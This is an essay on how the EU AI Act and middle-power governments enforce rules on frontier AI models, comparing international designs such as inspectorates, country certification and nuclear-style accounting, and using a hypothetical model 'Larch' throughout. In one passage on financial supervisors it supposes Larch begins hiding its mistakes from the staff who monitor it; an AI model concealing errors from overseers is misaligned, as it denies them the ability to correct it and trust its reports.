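The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides enforcement between the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the member states. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

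Suppose Norfield sells Larch in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Larch took ten times as many. Norfield must therefore test Larch, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act lets it do the testing itself. The AI Office can then step in by stages:

- It can ask Norfield for documents, and fine it for a false or incomplete answer.
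- If the answer is insufficient, or if there are signs of a serious risk, it can evaluate Larch. Norfield must give it access, which can include the source code.
- It can require Norfield to fix a problem, restrict access to Larch or withdraw it.
- It can fine Norfield up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the same combination of powers. If Norfield's turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

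National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. If a Portuguese company builds a hospital tool on top of Larch, the Portuguese authority supervises the tool. If the authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about Larch, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what is relevant. It can also ask for the Commission's own powers to be used against Norfield.

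| Task | Larch itself | A hospital tool that another company builds on Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | EU law, with details in a voluntary code of practice | EU law and technical standards |
| Test | Norfield, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | The tool's maker, then the national authority |
| Judge and penalize | The Commission | The national authority |
| Hear appeals | The EU's courts | National courts |

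This division suits a small country fairly well. Portugal needs people who can recognise when a hospital tool is failing and work out whether the fault lies in the tool or the model, but it doesn't need a laboratory that can test frontier models.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved more enforcement to Brussels in 2026 and postponed much of the rest. The AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a Larch chatbot from Norfield, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives national authorities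 time to hire specialists, but finance ministries could also use it to justify postponing the funding.

### Staff, borrowed experts and hired evaluators

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy. That probably left far fewer for AI auditing than the hundreds Stein and colleagues suggested. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

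The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a risk at European level, it can send the Office a formal alert, which can trigger an evaluation. Member states may call on the panel's experts for help with their own enforcement, though they may have to pay a fee. A country with six AI officials could therefore borrow a biosecurity specialist for the one case a year that needs her. She could solve that case without involving the officials, but they would need to work beside her to get better at handling the next one.

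The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 it also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other risks. A member state may therefore rely on the AI Office, which may in turn rely on a contractor, and someone has to be able to judge whether the contractor's test was sound. That job belongs mainly to the AI Office, so if it has too few testers of its own, all 27 member states share the weakness.

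National authorities are at very different stages. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and a year later Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* still said that states were expected to designate and fund them adequately.

Central enforcement by the EU has not stopped France and Germany from building their own expertise. Both have AI safety institutes, even though neither country can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They might have built more expertise if they had needed it for enforcement, but Malta would probably have built very little in either case.

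### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

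*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. As of late November, its published enforcement against frontier developers seems to have been limited to asking questions.

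Asking questions is a reasonable start, and officials will learn from the answers. But the Office can request information with little effort, while checking whether the answer is true may take a team several months. An open letter from three European nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers makes a similar point. As Uuk summarises it, the most demanding obligations depend on what developers say about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

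Pressure from Washington may also make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Norfield's lawyers would take that into account, because the threat of state intervention is less effective when a more powerful state backs the company.

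### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier developer to regulate nor the EU's market power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what middle powers have done so far to govern general-purpose AI. It uses the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use frontier models. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore.

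Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. When a completed search on a subject found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. An AI model proposed most of the classifications, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed every jurisdiction's results.

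The paper is still a draft, and its results may not hold for other countries because Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately. They based their categories partly on the EU's law, which makes the EU look more complete. They also recorded the powers each public body has on paper, but didn't check whether it had the staff, budget or skill to use them. The study is therefore good evidence about legal powers and duties, but provides little evidence about the other parts of domestic capacity.

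Only 85 of the 382 provisions were in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. (The paper's abstract mentions such a duty only in the EU, but its detailed findings include South Korea's.) In 90 of the 136 provisions, the usual assessor was the organisation being assessed, while 30 allowed for an independent assessor.

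Governments are preparing to test AI models without requiring developers to submit them. Thirty provisions assigned evaluation to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, toolkits or programmes without requiring any particular test. Schwab and colleagues call this pattern "capacity first, obligation deferred." Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Even the British institute, by far the best staffed of the national ones, tests models that companies choose to submit.

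A government that trains its testers first should avoid the mistake that banking regulators made before 2008. But the second step may never come. If an institute's reports don't oblige anyone to act, a legislator looking for savings may question the need for them.

### Where independent checks come from

When a middle power requires an independent check, it has often borrowed the idea from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the financial firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as banks already do with other important suppliers. In Dubai's international financial district, the data protection commissioner uses an existing power to accredit certification bodies to run the most explicit certification scheme in the sample.

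Borrowing an existing regulator's authority is quick because, for example, a financial supervisor already knows how to discipline a careless auditor. Banks will take its guidance seriously because it can cause them a lot of trouble. Schwab and colleagues found that 15 of the 55 "enforceable" pieces of guidance in their sample came from four financial documents, none of them a statute. "Enforceable" here means that the recommendation came from a body with enforcement powers.

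But the supervisor can reach only the firms it already supervises, and often only for the harms it already handles. Suppose a bank uses Larch to answer customers, and Larch begins to hide its mistakes from the staff who monitor it. If no money is missing and no data has leaked, the bank may have no duty to report this. Its supervisor might have no reason to ask about the problem, even though a frontier developer would want to know immediately.

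### Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore

A bill before Kenya's parliament would give the country strong legal powers by creating an AI commissioner who could enforce the rules, requiring AI providers to carry out assessments, and having a regulator accredit AI auditors. Until it passes, Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI. The government has also yet to set up the channel for reporting serious incidents that it promised in its national strategy. Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on testing methods.

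Nigeria's draft law would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and it would require a minister to publish a yearly evaluation of how well companies comply. But it contains no ban on dangerous uses or incident-reporting duty that met the study's criteria. The ministry could learn a good deal from writing the yearly evaluation if its own staff did the work.

Singapore has done almost the reverse. It publishes detailed testing guides, including a toolkit called AI Verify that names specific technical attacks, and its government has committed to testing frontier models itself. It has also suggested a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers. None of this is binding on developers. The government seems to want the same arrangement for AI that it already has for medicines, where it combines real expertise of its own with reliance on foreign assessments.

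Kenya and Nigeria may therefore acquire legal powers before they have people who can judge a test of Larch, while Singapore has more such people but has held back from creating the powers. It is hard to say who is better placed, because a statute can go unused for years without specialists to apply it, and specialists without a statute depend on companies' goodwill. For now, Norfield could ignore all three governments' views on how it tests Larch.

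Anton Leicht, the critic of Ball's scheme, thinks middle powers waste their effort when they try to restrain frontier developers, and should instead govern how AI is used at home. Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already do this. Very few of the provisions they found apply to developers before release.

### A world body that inspects companies

An international organisation that tests frontier models itself could help such countries. Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to see whether they do what they are supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the board urgent but wouldn't say whether anyone had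 agreed to set it up.

The Canadian plan is in tension with the body it is based on, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments but doesn't inspect banks. Unlike a committee of officials that makes recommendations, a body that tested AI models before release would need laboratories, hundreds of specialists and access to some of the world's most valuable secrets.

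An inspectorate would be efficient because Norfield would face one test instead of thirty, and the island state would get the same findings as Germany. But inspectors can enter a company only if the country where it operates lets them, and most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The inspectors would also do the testing for every member state, and the design includes nothing to teach anyone else how, so a country could receive findings for decades without ever employing a tester.

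### A world body that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a different design, limited to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's own regulators enforced them. It would certify jurisdictions, which would license and supervise companies such as Norfield themselves. The proposal draws on precedents including the UN's audits of aviation regulators.

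Certified countries would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other specialised hardware to those countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified itself. If Norfield's home country lost its certificate, Norfield could no longer sell Larch in certified countries, and a carmaker that had used Larch in its designs could no longer sell its cars there. Both companies would lobby their government to hire better regulators.

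A country's incentive to set up an adequate regulator depends on how much it trades. Suppose the regulator costs $20 million a year. A country that earns $500 million a year in profit from exporting AI-related goods to certified countries would lose far more by going without one. The island earns perhaps $1 million from such exports, so it would save $19 million a year by ignoring the scheme, unless it needed the imported chips. The poorest countries would therefore need money and training as well as the threat of losing trade.

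Banking has a similar scheme. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, grades countries' defences against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Nigeria joined the list in February 2023 and left it in October 2025, after completing an agreed plan. A penalty of that size can clearly give a finance ministry reason to act. It is harder to tell whether it produces good investigators or just better paperwork, and a regulator can pass an inspection and then let its posts fall vacant, as India's aviation regulator did.

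AI certification would be harder for two reasons. First, standards differ between jurisdictions. South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that single out models by a measurable property, and their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would count as a systemic risk in Europe but escape Korea's rules, which also require a model to meet two further conditions. Second, a trade ban would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can't tell from a car whether an engineer used Larch to design its brakes, and once AI contributes to almost everything, a ban on goods made with it would cover nearly all trade. A narrower ban on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would still hurt a frontier developer.

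The scheme would also fail to restrain the biggest producers if they stayed outside it. Certified countries could refuse to buy from the United States, but few governments would give up the best available models just because the country producing them wasn't certified.

### What nuclear inspectors expect from states

Nuclear safeguards combine both designs. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The standard agreement also requires each country to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency checks that system's findings with its own measurements.

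Nuclear material accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a site starts the year with 60 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. Its books should then show 65. If an inspector measures 64.6, someone has to explain the missing 0.4 kilograms, which may just be measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Countries need such records to meet their obligations, so the agency has an interest in training local officials. In 2020 it began a programme of longer-term help for national accounting systems, starting with seven countries.

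The duties also vary by country. A country with very little nuclear material can sign a simpler protocol that suspends many of the inspection rules. EU members share a regional accounting system through Euratom, the European nuclear community, so Luxembourg doesn't need a system as elaborate as France's.

An AI treaty could copy this by requiring every country to keep a register of its large data centres and who trains what in them. International inspectors would check the register. This would probably build more domestic capacity than international inspections alone, because the inspectors couldn't do their job without competent local officials. A country with no large data centre could file a short annual statement instead, and several neighbours could share one register.

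The analogy probably has limits, however. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they can learn very little about what Larch can do by counting the chips in a building. Local accounts are also reliable only if the government keeps them honestly. In the 1980s inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights to look for undeclared activity, and many countries granted them.

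Nuclear inspection rules are also loosest for the most powerful countries. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and only at sites they choose. If the United States and China won the same terms for AI, inspectors would spend their time in countries that train no frontier models.

| | Inspect companies | Certify countries | Nuclear-style accounting |
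|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines Larch | International inspectors | Norfield's home regulator | Home regulator keeps the records, inspectors check them |
| What each country must build | Very little | A regulator that meets the standard | A register and people who can maintain it |
| Penalty | Whatever the members agree | Loss of trade | Report to the members and the UN Security Council |
| Likely effect on domestic capacity | Substitutes for it | Builds it where trade losses outweigh the cost | Builds record-keeping more than testing |
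| Main weakness | Host country can refuse entry | Little pressure on countries that trade little or dominate the market | Computing power is a poor guide to danger |

### The Call for Control

Governments have so far agreed only on general aims. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement published by the office of the Finnish president on 21 September 2026, calls for companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach agreed levels of capability.

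Part of the second request concerns countries that can't test models themselves. It says governments should ensure that countries in all regions "have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A government could email the island a summary of someone else's findings on Larch, which would give the island access to an evaluation, or it could invite one of the island's officials to spend six months with the testers. The statement doesn't specify which kind of help governments should give or who would pay for it.

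On the day of publication, the Finnish list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, while *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) counts 20. Kenya and Singapore signed, but Nigeria did not. South Africa also signed, although Schwab and colleagues had found no South African rule of any kind on general-purpose AI in their four subjects. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

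### The Paris call

Companies as well as countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories on that date as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were not among the signatories, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

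Not every country that took part in the talks signed. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the video conference, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* does not name their countries among the signatories. Global News includes Japan among the first supporters, but the official list contradicts this.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results in a standard format. The repository could also contain test protocols and benchmarking tools. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will all study a new mechanism for international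 cooperation.

The promised repository could help a country without testers more than any of the other promises. If it included the software and methods behind a test, officials in Nairobi could run the test on the next model and learn by doing it. But the signatories will publish only non-sensitive material, so the repository would have to leave out the exact phrasing that got past Larch's safeguards and most details of tests for biological weapons. Officials would learn how to run the less sensitive tests but would still need a confidential channel for the worst results.

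Nothing in the call is legally binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He seems right about enforcement. Voluntary cooperation can still spread skills, because an agency can share its software without a treaty, but poorer countries have no claim to continued help if the sharing stops.

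### The risk of dependence

Shared bodies could make weaker countries permanently dependent on stronger ones. The countries with the best testers would decide which dangers to look for, and the others would come to rely on their conclusions. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country such as Kenya could record serious incidents in the EU's categories and pass them to the AI Office, which can force a developer to respond. They also cite a warning that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and the methods. Kenya would get an enforcer it couldn't otherwise afford, but its officials might spend their time completing reports for the EU.

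This worry has some precedent. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the only binding international treaty on the subject. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers of the committee responsible for the treaty in 2025, after the text was final.

Supporters of international enforcement can reply that most countries have no realistic alternative to it. If each of the UN's 193 members wanted ten technical staff, about a tenth of the British institute's number, they would need 1,930 people who can test frontier models. Even METR has trouble recruiting such people. A small state that insisted on its own institute would probably get a weak one, and might strip its other agencies of technical staff to fill it.

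The reply is convincing about testing but less so about deciding what to test and what to do with the results. The EU gives its members much more say in those decisions than most arrangements available to other countries. Malta relies almost completely on the AI Office, but it had a vote on the law that the Office enforces, it sits on the board that advises the Commission, and its authorities can ask the Commission to act against a developer. The island state, by contrast, has none of these rights over an institute in London or an auditor in San Francisco. If it joined a world body, a right to request a test would be more useful to it than another report, because its two officials could then ask for a test of what Larch does when it runs a small power grid.
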